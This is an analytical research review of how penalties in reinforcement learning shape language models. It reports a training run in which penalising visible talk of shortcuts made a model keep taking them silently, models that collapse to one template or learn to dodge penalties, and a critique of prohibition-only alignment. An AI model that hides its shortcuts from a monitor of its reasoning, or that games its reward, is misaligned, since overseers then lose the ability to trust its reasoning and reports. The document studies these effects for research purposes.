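According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126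 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two solutions but discusses it in only one. A scorer that sees the reasoning is more likely to penalize that solution. The other then gets the better score, so training makes the model less likely to discuss the shortcut but no less likely to take it. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when they penalized cheating with a monitor that read only the wording of programs.

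Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about its shortcuts. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the figures come from training itself, so they do not show whether the model would have started mentioning its shortcuts again once the penalty stopped.

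### Penalties that are too small or too large

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A valid diagram received a reward between 0 and 1 for its quality. For invalid diagrams, they compared a penalty of −1 with a reward of 0.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty made no significant difference to the quality of the diagrams. A likely reason is that training standardized the scores within each group of four. Valid diagrams typically earned about 0.8, so an invalid one came last in its group with or without the penalty. Rombach and colleagues suggest instead that supervised training had already made invalid diagrams rare, leaving little to penalize, but their own figures show that only 36 of the model's 105 test diagrams were valid after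 supervised training alone.

Removing the penalty led Qwen 2.5 14B to produce nearly the same simple diagram for every description. Its score for following the notation's rules fell from 0.888 to 0.750, while its readability score rose. The drop was probably not a fluke of one training run, because the rule-following score was between 0.875 and 0.895 in four runs with equal weights and a penalty, but 0.750 and 0.784 in the two runs without a penalty.

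Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety because different descriptions need different valid diagrams. But the model that used a single template produced slightly more valid diagrams (104 of 105) than the model with the penalty (101). The penalty may instead have slowed convergence on one template because, once scores were standardized within each group, small differences in quality counted for less. In a group where three valid diagrams earn 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and the fourth is invalid, lowering the invalid score from 0 to −1 hardly changes that diagram's advantage, but it cuts the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams from 0.29 to 0.13.

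Large penalties can cause a different problem. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small model to write social-media posts, with separate penalties for repetition, copying the prompt, lack of variety and other faults. The penalties could subtract up to 0.85 from a post's reward, while a good post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began repeating simple text, including its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans concluded that it was learning to avoid penalties instead of learning to write well, and they cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent.

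That is plausible, since a dull post that avoids every penalty can outscore a lively one that incurs several. But the evidence is weak, because Krishnan and Evans also reworded the instructions and did not run a comparison that changed only the penalties. They also give 0.85 as both the total that caused the problem and the total after the fix.

### The argument for training only on what is wrong

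Despite such failures, some researchers think developers should rely mainly on penalties. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that people can say what is wrong with an answer far more reliably than what would make it better. Which answer is better depends on who is asking and why, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to flatter. Someone can check whether an answer invents a citation or contains malware without judging which answer is better.

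Cheng concludes from this that "adding a new prohibition never re-opens a previously closed region," since each prohibition removes some of the answers a model might give. With enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable. Cheng takes Zhu and colleagues' success with penalties alone as support.

The claim is true of a list of rules, because adding a rule against invented citations does not lift an earlier rule against malware. But a negative update moves probability from one answer to others, which may include answers that earlier updates had made rare. In the example of the model that answered 6, 7 or 2, penalizing the 6 also made a 2 more likely. If developers had penalized the 2 earlier, the new penalty would have partly undone the old one.

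Cheng presents no experiments, and existing ones only partly fit the argument. By Cheng's account, more prohibitions should leave better answers, but Zhu and colleagues' models got worse after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. In Google's run, the penalty made one kind of reasoning rarer and silent shortcuts more common. Someone could add a rule against silent shortcuts, but a scorer would first have to detect them.

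Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to teach through prohibitions, and proposes using preferences for those and penalties for safety and factual accuracy. This division is reasonable, but it does not make the effects of the penalties permanent, because further training can still change the same weights.

### Do larger or more reliable penalties last longer?

The experiments on return do not show how the form of the punishment affects what happens afterward, which is the question animal researchers studied most. Throughout, He and colleagues gave the planted answer a score of −1, checked for it automatically in every sampled answer, and spread the penalty over all the tokens the model had generated. They therefore did not test whether a larger penalty, a lower detection rate or more precise targeting of the penalty would have changed how much cheating returned.

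The closest He and colleagues came to varying intensity was changing the number of answers per question. In the experiment with insecure code, raising that number from 8 to 24 reduced the misaligned answers left after GRPO from about 26 in 800 to 12. A larger group can give a rare bad answer a larger negative advantage, but they capped every advantage at 2, and one very bad answer in a group of eight can already reach that cap. The extra answers probably helped in another way, perhaps by making the sample more likely to include a rare bad answer.

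Other researchers varied the penalty but measured its effects during training. Jiang and colleagues changed its size, and Rad and colleagues changed how often the checker made mistakes. Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on particular tokens and measured accuracy. To test durability, researchers could combine these methods with He and colleagues' reactivation. They would train copies of one cheating model with different penalty sizes, detection rates or ways of dividing the penalty among tokens, and stop each copy when its cheating had fallen to the same level. They would have to leave out the division by the standard deviation, or the different penalty sizes might produce the same updates. They would then give every copy the same further training, first on unrelated problems and then on the old examples.
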